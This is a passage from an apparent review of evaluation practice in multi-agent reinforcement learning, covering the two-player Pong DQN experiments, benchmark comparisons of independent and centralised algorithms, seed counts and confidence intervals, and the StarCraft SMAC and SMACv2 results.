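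The evidence that drift is responsible is weaker. According to the main text, the error's variance rises with grid size, but the appendix reports larger variance on small grids and nearly flat curves on many large ones. The agents are also less independent than the title suggests, since they share one network and one replay buffer. An update based on one agent's experience can change every agent's policy at once.

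The shared buffer also makes the age of the training data vary greatly between conditions. If it stores every step of every agent, its 100,000 transitions cover at least 780 full-length episodes for two agents on the smallest grid, but fewer than four for 144 agents on a grid of side 24. Coordination worked well in the condition with the oldest data, so stale replay is unlikely to be the main reason it failed in the crowded ones.

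Yamaguchi also tested removing the label that identifies the acting agent to the shared network. The three regimes disappeared, and success no longer varied with density. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the drift, and that the drift disappears without them. These runs covered only grids of side 8 and 16, with 25 seeds.

The conclusion also depends on a change in the definition of drift. The main analysis defines it as change in $P_i^t$ over time, but the appendix on labels defines it as the difference between one agent's $P_i^t$ and the average across agents. Unlabelled agents may all face the same effective environment, but that environment still changes whenever the shared policy does. Removing the labels also made the network's gradients several times larger, so it altered the training in more than one way. A more direct test would freeze the policies at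 intervals and estimate $P_i^t$ by simulation, with and without labels.

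## How an evaluation is set up, from two Pong players to benchmark comparisons

Much of the doubt about Yamaguchi's three regimes came from experimental design choices, such as when to end an episode. Any experiment that puts several single-agent algorithms into one environment involves such choices, and they affect both what the agents do and whether the researcher notices it. Early experiments with two Pong players show this clearly because the game is simple and the researchers mainly varied the reward for scoring. Benchmark comparisons involve the same choices, but their effects are harder to isolate because many algorithms are run on many games.

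### What the researcher has to decide

Before training, the researcher sets the algorithm's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the network. These can differ considerably between two DQN programs. The researcher also chooses the rewards and what each agent observes. Agents may receive the same information, as when two Pong players both see the whole screen, or different information, as when two robots each have their own camera.

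Another choice is who trains with whom. An agent can learn against a scripted opponent, a separate network that is also learning, or a copy of itself. The choice of partner also matters in testing, since an agent may do well with its training partner and badly with an unfamiliar one. Researchers check this by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

To find the effect of one choice, the researcher has to hold the others fixed, which can be difficult. For example, lowering the reward for a goal from 1 to 0 changes the players' incentives, but it also makes the rewards smaller overall, which can itself affect how a network learns.

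The outcome of training also depends partly on chance. The seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, determines the network's initial weights and its exploratory moves. Measuring how much the outcome varies between runs requires repeating the training with several seeds, because playing many test games with one trained pair only shows how much that pair's games vary.

### Why the score is not enough

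When a single agent learns in a fixed environment, a rising return means it is improving. In a two-player zero-sum game where neither side has an advantage, equally strong players can each expect a return of zero, whether they are beginners who miss every ball or experts. If the reward curve stays flat at zero, the players could therefore be improving rapidly, not learning at all, or cycling between strategies as in matching pennies.

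A shared reward rises with skill, but it may not show how the agents earned it. Suppose both Pong players lose a point whenever the ball goes out. They can lose fewer points per minute by rallying well, or by leaving the ball out of play as long as possible. In mixed settings, a predator's score may rise because it hunts better or because its prey has got worse at escaping.

One remedy is to test the trained agents against fixed opponents, or to measure their exploitability by searching for the opponent that beats them most heavily. Another is to count what the agents do, using behaviour metrics that are separate from the reward.

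### Two DQN agents in one game of Pong

In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues gave each Pong paddle its own DQN, with the same network design and settings as the Atari agent. Both networks received the screen image and chose among four actions: up, down, stand still, and fire, which serves the ball. When a player let the ball past, it received a fixed reward of −1 and its opponent received $\rho$, which the researchers varied from −1 to +1.

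With $\rho=1$ this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. With $\rho=-1$ both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their rewards are identical. Values in between give mixed games. To keep the training signal equally strong, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values summed to the same total under every scheme. At $\rho=0$, for example, the absolute values of the four entries in the reward table sum to half as much as at $\rho=\pm1$, so the rewards have to be doubled.

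Each pair trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, or 12.5 million decisions per agent, with one decision every fourth frame. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first million steps. After each epoch the two networks played ten test games to 21 points, with exploration cut to 0.01. The researchers recorded three metrics:

- Paddle bounces per point measure how long the players keep the ball in play.
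- Wall bounces per paddle bounce measure how sharply they angle their shots.
- Serving time is the number of steps before the player that has just scored puts the ball back into play.

The researchers found these events in the game's memory. They also wanted to record the ball's speed and how often it hit the side of a paddle, but that would have required analysing the images frame by frame.

In the competitive game, both agents missed almost every ball at first. By the end they could sustain fairly long exchanges and served quickly, but the ball still bounced off the walls about once per shot. The cooperative agents learned to send the ball straight across, and wall bounces fell towards zero. In some exchanges, both paddles moved to the upper edge of the screen and passed the ball horizontally between them, apparently indefinitely. Exploration does less harm there because a random move can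 only push a paddle down, and the paddle returned to the edge at the next step.

The cooperative agents also stopped serving. In the test games, agents act at random 1 per cent of the time, and a quarter of those actions press fire, which serves the ball. An agent that never chooses to serve therefore waits an expected $1/(0.01\times0.25)=400$ steps before serving by chance. Tampuu and colleagues found waits of about this length for every $\rho\le0$. At these settings neither outcome of a point brings a positive reward, so serving can lead only to a penalty or to no reward. Waiting does not cancel the penalties, because a game still has to reach 21 points, but discounting makes later penalties count for less. Whether this stalling is emergent behaviour or simply what the reward favours is a separate question.

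Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) gave figures for each value of $\rho$ in a preprint of the same title. They did not mention rescaling the rewards, so the rows may also reflect differences in training signal strength. The ranges are standard deviations across test games.

| $\rho$ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Serving time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
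| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

The three metrics do not change together. At $\rho=0$ the agents already avoid serving, as cooperative agents do, but once the ball is moving they play short, angled exchanges. This fits the incentives, because scoring carries no penalty and removes the risk of conceding. A researcher who recorded only serving time would have classed these agents as cooperative.

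For $\rho$ between −1 and 0, keeping the ball in play forever is still the best outcome for both players. But a player that expects the rally to end soon would rather lose $|\rho|$ by scoring than a full point by conceding. As $\rho$ falls towards −1, shots straighten gradually, but rally length jumps between −0.5 and −0.75. (The published text gives 0.75, evidently omitting the minus sign.) According to the published version, two of the test games at −0.75 never reached the horizontal rally, so probably almost no individual game was close to the preprint's average of about 410 bounces.

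When $\rho$ was positive, the agents served more readily than the average reward would justify. Equal players each receive an average reward of $(\rho-1)/2$ per point, which is −0.25 at $\rho=0.5$. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that a server may still expect to gain when its opponent is badly placed. Overestimated returns could also contribute, since both networks usually predicted a return of about 0.5 in the zero-sum game, where two equal players can expect zero.

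To test whether training against another learner produced better players, the researchers matched a competitive agent against a DQN that had trained for equally long against the game's built-in opponent. The competitive agent was behind in the early epochs because its training partner had also started out unable to play. After 50 epochs, it won by an average of 21 to 2.

They then tested both agents against four versions of a hand-coded player that keeps its paddle level with the ball. The weakest version moves every fourth frame, as often as the DQNs, and the strongest moves every frame. The agent that had trained with another learner lost to the strongest version by 1.3 points on average, beat the next by 4.3, and beat the two weakest 21 to 2. The agent that had trained against the built-in opponent lost to all four. It had learned to exploit an apparent weakness in that opponent, a strategy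 that did not work against any other player.

These tests give an absolute scale that the training rewards lack. The main uncertainty comes from the number of training runs, since Tampuu and colleagues describe ten test games with different seeds for each reward scheme but no repeated training. Another pair of networks might have found the horizontal rally at −0.5 or missed it at −0.75, so the exact location of the jump may not mean much.

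### From describing behaviour to comparing algorithms

Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested whether independent DQN and PPO performed as well as algorithms built for several agents. They used four games from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2022) added three games in a journal version of the same title and reported more of the results as numbers. Both versions used five training seeds and the default hyperparameters of existing software.

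The benchmark comparisons tested the independent learners against methods including MAPPO, which is PPO with a centralised critic, RMAPPO, which adds memory, and MADDPG, which also uses a centralised critic. QMIX and COMA are designed to estimate each agent's contribution to a team reward, CommNet lets agents exchange messages, and DRON is a version of DQN that models its opponent.

Pong was one of the four games, but the experiment differed from the earlier one in nearly every respect:

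| Choice | Tampuu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One for each paddle | One shared network with a label for the paddle |
| Input | Screen images | The game's 128 bytes of memory |
| Version of DQN | Original Atari settings | Double DQN with two further improvements |
| Training | 12.5 million steps | 12 million steps |
| Test | Ten games to 21 points | Three episodes of at most 200 steps for each pairing and seat, repeated over five seeds |
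| Main record | Bounces and serving time | Win rate against other algorithms |

In the cooperative version of Space Invaders, two players shoot at aliens and receive the sum of their scores. MAPPO did best, but DQN did better than QMIX, COMA and CommNet. The players can pass through each other and do well without coordinating, so the game is a weak test of teamwork. Replacing individual rewards with a team reward did not worsen DQN's performance.

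The other cooperative game, Simple Reference, requires communication because each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only its partner can identify. Plain DQN averaged −66.0, and a recurrent version, DRQN, averaged −52.8. Lee and colleagues judged DRQN to be level with the multi-agent algorithms. It beat CommNet (−58.2) and came fairly close to QMIX (−46.2), but it trailed MAPPO (−38.0) by more than it led plain DQN.

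For the competitive games, the researchers saved the trained networks and played them against each other. These are the win rates from the journal version, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Boxing | Pong | Space War |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 94 | 88 | 70 |
| DRON | 84 | 90 | 68 |
| PPO | 68 | 36 | 52 |
| MAPPO | 64 | 40 | 66 |
| RMAPPO | 64 | 24 | 76 |
| MADDPG | 54 | 28 | 72 |

DQN was first or second in Pong and Boxing and close to the leaders in Space War, where ships fire missiles that bounce off walls. Draws inflate the win rates, because each draw counted as a win for both sides. Without draws, the rates in each column would average 50. If $d$ per cent of the games are drawn, they average $50+d/2$. Boxing averages 71 and Space War 67, so roughly 43 and 35 per cent of those games must have been drawn. Only about 2 per cent of Pong games were drawn, so its win rates are much easier to interpret.

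The mixed game, Simple Tag, has three predators and one faster prey. All the predators gain when one of them catches the prey, and the prey loses the same amount. The average predator score was 3.2 for DQN and 2.5 for PPO, compared with 13.4 for MAPPO and 14.0 for RMAPPO. Lee and colleagues concluded that independently trained predators learned to play individually but not to hunt together.

The scores alone do not establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. The training curves show each predator team against prey that learned by the same algorithm, so DQN's predators may have scored poorly because DQN's prey was good at dodging. Testing DQN's predators against MAPPO's prey, and MAPPO's predators against DQN's prey, would distinguish between the two explanations.

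PPO's prey averaged −47.0, while its predators gained only 2.5. Each capture adds as much to the predators' score as it takes from the prey's, so about 44.5 points of the prey's loss must have come from the penalty it pays for leaving the playing area. The same calculation for DQN attributes only 1.7 points to the penalty. PPO's predators may have caught little partly because their prey was often out of bounds.

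Lee and colleagues reported a similar failure to cooperate in Simple Adversary, where two agents try to approach a target without revealing it to a third. Yet the pair trained with PPO had the highest score, 34.2, compared with 10.8 for the best multi-agent algorithm. The pair's reward rises when the adversary is far from the target, and PPO's adversary did far worse than any other. The pair's high score could therefore reflect either skilful deception or an adversary that had learned very little.

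### Untuned baselines, shared networks and seats

Using default settings for every algorithm can make a comparison unfair when the defaults come from different programs, as they did in the 2021 version by Lee and colleagues. The two clear winners at Pong, DQN and DRON, came from the same software library and had the larger networks, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. PPO, MAPPO, RMAPPO and MADDPG had two layers of 64. DQN also included three improvements that DRQN lacked, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of DRQN's memory.

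Comparing algorithms with similar settings is more informative. DQN and DRON won 88 and 90 per cent of their Pong matches. PPO and MAPPO, which used the same network size, learning rate and clipping range, won 36 and 40 per cent. In each pair, the independent algorithm won almost as often as the multi-agent one, which is fairly good evidence that treating the opponent as part of the environment does little harm to performance in Pong. Because win rates differed much more between the pairs than within them, these results are only weak evidence that independent algorithms are better in general.

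Lee and colleagues also found PPO weak in most of their games and attributed this to its sensitivity to implementation and hyperparameters. A single setting can have a large effect. In the experiments for *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with simulated robots, lowering PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three PPO variants on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them from below a rival method to above it.

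Parameter sharing complicates the comparison further. Lee and colleagues used a shared network in Pong but separate ones in Simple Tag, because predators and prey have different observations and actions. They suggested that the predators failed to cooperate because they did not share parameters. But MAPPO's predators did not share parameters either and scored much higher, so the lack of sharing may have made cooperation harder but cannot be the whole explanation.

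In Pong, sharing one network between both players works only if the network can identify which paddle it controls. Without a label identifying the paddle, all the algorithms struggled except RMAPPO, which could infer its side from its memory of earlier moves. Sharing also trains the network on both sides of the screen, whereas each DQN in the earlier experiment played on only one.

The side each algorithm plays on matters because the player on the right serves first, and the winner of each point serves next. If the right-hand player won 60 per cent of matches between equally good algorithms, an algorithm tested only on the right would appear stronger, with a win rate 20 percentage points higher than its opponent's. Lee and colleagues removed this bias by having every pair swap sides and repeat the matches.

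### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have known about most of these problems for years. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) examined the evaluation methods of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and proposed a common procedure. It notes that sensible methods for evaluating single agents can often be used directly when all agents share a reward. They are harder to apply to competition, where a score also depends on the choice of opponent.

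Five seeds, as in Lee's study, is still a small number. If the final scores follow a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

on either side of the mean of $n$ runs, where $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that allows for having estimated $s$ from so few runs. This comes to $1.24s$ with five seeds and $0.47s$ with twenty. In the *CRAX* experiments, the interval shrank from about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, simply because the first three runs happened to agree.

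Averages reported without intervals are worse, because an altered algorithm will have the higher average about half the time even if the change has no effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues that found this problem in comparisons based on five runs per Atari game. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once they accounted for the uncertainty. They recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of results before averaging. This gives steadier rankings but can hide rare behaviour. In the ten Pong games at $\rho=-0.75$, it would discard the two in which the players never settled into a rally.

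Running more seeds does not make up for poor tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that results varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92 per cent of the cases it compared, or 83 per cent after removing outlying settings. Many researchers do not have the budget to search 200 settings for each algorithm and dataset, so they have to choose between trying more settings and repeating the best ones.

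Recent multi-agent studies make this choice differently. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) ran 100 test episodes after every 50,000 training steps and kept the inventors' recommended settings for newly added algorithms. It reports results from the best policy in each run, which helps show what an algorithm can achieve but tends to overstate the performance of one whose results rise and fall. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tuned its algorithms separately for small, medium and large problems and selected settings by average return over the last fifth of the evaluations, which favours algorithms that continue to perform well.

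*TANDEM* (2026) uses one trained policy per method and 100 test episodes in environments the agents had not seen in training. A statistical test on those episodes can show that one trained policy is better than another, but not that the same method would win again with a different seed. The paper therefore limits its comparisons to the one seed it used.

Methods for recording behaviour have also developed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls multi-agent evaluation "fragile" and recommends reporting more than the team's return. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) urges researchers to analyse games individually instead of relying on a combined score. In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues profile populations of agents by their social abilities, because a ranking by score reveals little about behaviour such as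 following conventions.

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) ran something close to a large-scale version of the Pong experiment. They trained 16 algorithms on 20 mixed-motive environments, with seven seeds and three kinds of reward: private, cooperative, and an integrated reward that also reflects how much the agents depend on each other. The study covered 6,720 combinations and cost about $10,500 in computing. Changing the training reward doesn't change the environment's payoffs, so researchers can compare the resulting behaviour on a single scale. In Pong, changing $\rho$ changed both the training signal and the game's payoffs.

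Pant and Yu also audited the agents' behaviour separately from their returns and supplied simple policies for comparison, including 101 that each cooperate at a fixed level. The simple policies help because even the best of 16 learning algorithms may do no better than an agent that never changes its action, and ranking the algorithms against each other would not show this.

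## Agents that share one reward

When all agents receive the same reward, an agent that stands idle while its partner wins the game receives as much reward as the partner, so its learning algorithm reinforces standing idle. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. They developed centralised critics and factored value functions partly to solve it, and many expected independent learners to perform much worse. Experiments with independent PPO from 2020 onwards changed that view, although much of the evidence came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which proved easier than researchers had thought.

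### Rewarded for a partner's work

Suppose two units, A and B, fight a one-step battle. A deals 10 points of damage if it has an enemy in range, which happens half the time. B either fires, dealing 2 points, or waits, and early in training it does each half the time. B cannot see whether A has a target. The team reward is the total damage, which averages 6 points.

If both units learn with PPO, B's own critic knows nothing about A's situation and always predicts 6. A centralised critic sees whether A has a target and predicts 11 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. B's estimated advantage is the reward minus the prediction:

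| A has a target | B's action | Team reward | Advantage with B's own critic | Advantage with a centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Waits | 10 | +4 | −1 |
| Yes | Fires | 12 | +6 | +1 |
| No | Waits | 0 | −6 | −1 |
| No | Fires | 2 | −4 | +1 |

The update makes waiting more likely in the first row, where B did nothing, and discourages firing in the last row, where firing was right. These errors cancel over many battles because firing averages +1 and waiting −1, so the independent learner improves slowly but is not permanently misled. A's luck shifts the reward by 5 in either direction, so B needs about 50 trials of each action before the true difference of 2 is twice its standard error, whereas one trial of each is enough with an accurate centralised critic.

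A critic that sees only the state helps less if A decides at random whether to shoot. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) handles this case by estimating the value of the joint action. It then subtracts the average value over agent $i$'s own alternatives, with everyone else's actions held fixed:

$$A_i = Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i)\,Q(s,a_i',a_{-i})$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. If A shoots and B waits, the first term is 10 and the second is 11, so B's advantage is −1 no matter how likely A was to shoot.

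Factored value functions apply a similar idea to Q-learning. Value decomposition networks (VDN) give each agent its own Q-function and train these functions so that their sum predicts the team's return. In the example, the sum fits all four outcomes only if B's value for firing is 2 higher than its value for waiting. QMIX replaces the sum with a small network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can then choose its own highest-valued action, and the combined choice also maximises the team's estimate. But neither method can represent the payoffs of the climbing game, where the same action is excellent or disastrous depending on what the partner does.

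### From shared networks to the StarCraft benchmark

Single-agent algorithms were an early choice for deep cooperative learning. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) extended single-agent policy gradient, temporal-difference and actor-critic methods to teams without explicit communication. They used parameter sharing, and some of their tasks involved hundreds of agents.

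Two years later, methods designed for teams seemed clearly better. Much of the evidence came from SMAC, a set of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. A separate agent controls each allied unit, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. A unit observes the position, health and type of other units within a radius of 9 and can shoot within a radius of 6. All allies receive the same reward for damage, kills and victory, scaled to a maximum total of about 20.

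Good teams learn tactics that are not specified in this reward. In focus fire, they attack one enemy together until it dies. In kiting, they lure enemies into a chase while staying out of reach. On the corridor map, six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 attackers. These tactics are learned, but they are not entirely surprising, because the designers chose battles that require them.

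Independent Q-learning (IQL), here a DQN with memory and shared parameters, had an average win rate of 31 per cent across the 14 maps, compared with 53 per cent for VDN and 65 per cent for QMIX. On 3s5z, a battle between two identical teams of eight, IQL won 10 per cent of games, a script that sent the whole team against the nearest enemy won 42 per cent, and QMIX won 97 per cent. COMA averaged about 18 per cent overall, less than IQL, although it was designed to address credit assignment.

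*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested independent PPO (IPPO). The units shared one actor and one critic, but the critic received only the local observations of the unit it was evaluating. IPPO beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps. It also beat another group's published results for MAPPO, which gives PPO a centralised critic, by 80 per cent to 0 on corridor and 60 to 9 on 6h_vs_8z. IPPO did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps when its critic received the full state.

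Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found both versions of PPO strong. The table compares their median win rates, in per cent, with the 2019 results from Samvelyan and colleagues:

| Map | Allies v. enemies | IQL, 2019 | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2021 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 8 v. 8 | 10 | 97 | 88 | 97 | 97 |
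| bane_vs_bane | 24 v. 24 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 v. 6 | 49 | 70 | 76 | 88 | 89 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 v. 30 | 0 | 49 | 39 | 70 | 94 |
| MMM2 | 10 v. 12 | 0 | 69 | 88 | 87 | 91 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 v. 8 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| corridor | 6 v. 24 | 0 | 1 | 84 | 98 | 100 |

QMIX's own win rate on corridor rose from 1 to 84 per cent between the two studies. Some of the improvement since 2019 therefore came from training and tuning, and the low IQL scores are not a fair measure of what independent Q-learning could have achieved by 2021.

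The critic's input may explain why MAPPO did so much worse in 2020. SMAC's global state leaves out details relevant to a particular unit, such as its label, available actions and distance from other units. Yu and colleagues found that a critic using only this state did worse on difficult maps, and that adding the unit's own observation gave strong results.

When a unit dies during a battle, it can no longer act but the team reward continues, so the critic has to predict rewards that the unit cannot influence. This happened in about 20 per cent of steps on most maps. For those steps, replacing the critic's input with zeros and the unit's label worked better than giving it information about the ongoing battle or discarding the steps.

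### Where independent learners fall behind

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021). They tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and then trained it with five seeds on every task.

The simplest task was the climbing game, played for 25 rounds. IPPO and MAPPO scored 175 in every run, or 7 per round, out of a possible 275, or 11 per round. MAPPO's centralised critic did not help it escape the poorer equilibrium. IQL averaged 195, and its mean and reported spread are consistent with two runs at 11 per round, one at 7 and two at the safe reward of 5. In the related game with penalties, all nine algorithms earned the safe reward of 2 instead of 10 once the penalty reached −25.

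Other tasks separated the algorithms more clearly. These are the average returns with shared parameters:

| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small warehouse, two robots | 0.3 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.1 |
| Small warehouse, four robots | 0.7 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.3 |
| Larger warehouse, four robots | 0.1 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.1 |
| Foraging on a large grid, three agents | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
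| Speaker and listener | −18.4 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −11.6 |

In the warehouse task, robots collect shelves and earn a reward only for a completed delivery. Each robot sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. Four robots can block each other in the narrow passages, and in that case MAPPO's centralised critic helps a great deal. Two robots rarely get in each other's way, and IPPO, which has no centralised critic, does almost as well as MAPPO. In the foraging task, where an agent can do fairly well by walking to food and trying to pick it up, the centralised critic makes no difference.

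Papoudakis and colleagues attribute part of IQL's weakness to its replay buffer, which stores experience gathered with earlier versions of its teammates. However, they gave the algorithms without a replay buffer ten times as much experience (40 million steps instead of 4 million in the warehouse) because those algorithms use each sample less often. This difference makes it impossible to tell how much of the gap between IQL and IPPO comes from stale data. QMIX also failed in the warehouse with 4 million steps, so independent learning cannot be the only reason for IQL's failure.

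Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, shows a similar effect of hidden information. With two players, Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between the average scores of IPPO (24.0) and MAPPO (23.9). With five players, IPPO fell to 20.8, while MAPPO, whose critic could see the player's own cards during training, scored 23.0. More players also make it harder to work out who deserves credit, so it is unclear how much of the five-player gap comes from hidden information.

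### Explaining PPO's success

One explanation is that PPO's clipping limits how fast teammates' policies change. If nine teammates each become 20 per cent more likely to take a particular action, the probability of all nine actions occurring together rises by a factor of $1.2^9$, or about 5.2. With a limit of 5 per cent, the factor is about 1.6. Clipping discourages changes beyond the limit but does not rule them out.

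When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from both the actor and the critic, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they tested. Clipping the actor's updates was the essential part. To check whether clipping helped only by slowing learning, they lowered the learning rate of the unclipped version, but this did not restore performance. In Yu's experiments with MAPPO, clipping ranges of 0.2 or more often led to worse results, while a range of 0.05 made learning slower but more stable.

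These experiments show that clipping matters, but they do not show that it works by making teammates more predictable, because unclipped PPO can also fail when it learns alone. A better test would measure the effect of clipping both when teammates are learning and when their policies are frozen. Clipping is also not always necessary. In the experiments by Papoudakis and colleagues, IA2C, an independent actor-critic method without clipping, scored 0.89 on the large foraging grid, while IPPO scored 0.77.

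Tuning also accounts for some of the differences. Single-agent PPO implementations often split each batch into 32 or 64 parts and make tens of passes over it. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO solved none of the maps in that comparison when each batch was split into four parts, while using the whole batch was best on 22 of 23 maps. Fifteen passes were consistently worse than five or ten. Default settings from single-agent software could therefore make PPO look like a poor choice for teams.

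Even researchers who tune carefully can get very different results. In Yu's study, IPPO won 97 per cent of battles on the map 3s5z. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, it earned an average return of only 13.4 out of about 20 on the same map, even though they had tuned it on that map, while MAPPO earned 20.4.

Parameter sharing makes a large difference on hard maps. Without it, MAPPO's win rate fell from 91 to 13 per cent on MMM2 and from 88 to 11 per cent on 6h_vs_8z, but barely changed on two easier maps. With sharing, a team of ten agents gives one network ten times as much data as a single agent would. Because the agents in independent PPO (IPPO) share parameters, "independent" refers only to the critic's input. Sharing cannot explain why IPPO did better than IQL, because the IQL agents in the 2019 benchmark also shared parameters.

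The remaining explanation is that the StarCraft battles required less coordination than they seemed to. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspected this because IPPO still failed in a simple game with relative overgeneralisation. They suggested that agents in StarCraft can break a difficult joint decision into a series of easier ones.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found a more basic weakness in the benchmark. They trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's label, so the units could not see teammates, enemies or even their own health. Such a policy can learn only which actions to take at each time step. When trained with MAPPO, it performed as well as a policy with normal observations on 3s5z and three other maps. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX could learn a good policy of this kind on all but four maps.

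Policies that followed a fixed sequence of actions worked because each battle started with the same units in the same positions and varied little between games. Such a sequence can include focus fire, so the units' actions may fit together well even though the units do not have to respond to one another during play. IQL's 10 per cent win rate on 3s5z in 2019 was therefore a failure to find a sequence that would have worked almost every time.

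However, memorised sequences cannot explain IPPO's best results. In 2020, IPPO beat QMIX on three hard maps, all of which were among the four that required observations (corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m).

SMACv2 removes the shortcut by randomising the units and their starting positions, and policies that receive no observations fail on all of its maps. Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with three seeds. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, which suggests the centralised critic added little even when the units had to react to what they saw. Both won roughly half their battles against teams of equal size and very few when their 20 units faced 23.

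In a harder version of these battles, only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it, so teammates must infer the enemy's position from that unit's behaviour. MAPPO and QMIX came close to solving several of the battles when all units could see nearby enemies, but they struggled to win many under this restriction. Access to the full state during training did not teach the units to pass on what they saw.

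### A shared code for naming images

In other experiments, agents have an explicit channel for passing on information. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), by Lazaridou and colleagues, trained two networks on a referential game, a modern version of the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game. Each round has four steps:

1. Both players see two images, but only the sender knows which one is the target.
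2. The sender chooses one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The symbols have no meaning at the start.
3. The receiver sees the symbol and chooses an image.
4. Both players receive a reward if the receiver chose the target, and neither does otherwise.

*ReferentialGym* (2020), a framework for building such experiments, calls this version fully observable because the sender sees both images. In other versions, the sender sees only the target.

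At first the receiver is right half the time by chance. Suppose each pair shows an animal and an object, and the sender happens to use symbol 3 for 60 per cent of animal targets and 40 per cent of object targets. A receiver that chooses the animal when it sees symbol 3 will be right 60 per cent of the time, so learning strengthens that response. Once the receiver does this 80 per cent of the time, the sender succeeds with symbol 3 in 80 per cent of rounds with an animal target and only 20 per cent of those with an object, which strengthens its tendency to use symbol 3 for animals. Another sender and receiver could just as easily settle on a different symbol.

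The shared reward also creates a credit-assignment problem when agents learn to communicate. If the sender chooses a suitable symbol but the receiver guesses wrong, the update makes the sender less likely to use that symbol again.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that the networks learned to coordinate, but their symbols did not necessarily correspond to human categories. A symbol only had to distinguish two images to earn the reward, so it could refer to any visible difference between them. When the two players saw different pictures of the same kinds of things, such as two breeds of dog, superficial details became less useful and the symbols' meanings moved closer to ordinary categories. The designers supplied the channel, the vocabulary and the reason to communicate, while the mapping between symbols and images emerged from the interaction.

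### Cooperation when only victory counts

Two untrained agents playing the referential game earn a reward in half the rounds. But in a battle that rewards only victory, they may never earn a reward, which leaves ordinary PPO with nothing to learn from. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach a specified goal instead. In StarCraft-style battles, the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero.

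Their method runs a single-agent algorithm called contrastive reinforcement learning independently for each unit, with shared parameters. One network, $\phi$, turns an observation and action into a list of numbers, and another, $\psi$, does the same for a goal. The critic scores an action by how close the two lists are:

$$f(o_i,a_i,g)=-\lVert\phi(o_i,a_i)-\psi(g)\rVert$$

Training moves each action's list of numbers closer to the lists for outcomes that the team later reached and further from the lists for randomly chosen outcomes. A lost battle that leaves the enemy at half health is still an example of how to reduce the enemy to half health. The actor then chooses actions that score well for the commanded goal, even if the team has never reached it.

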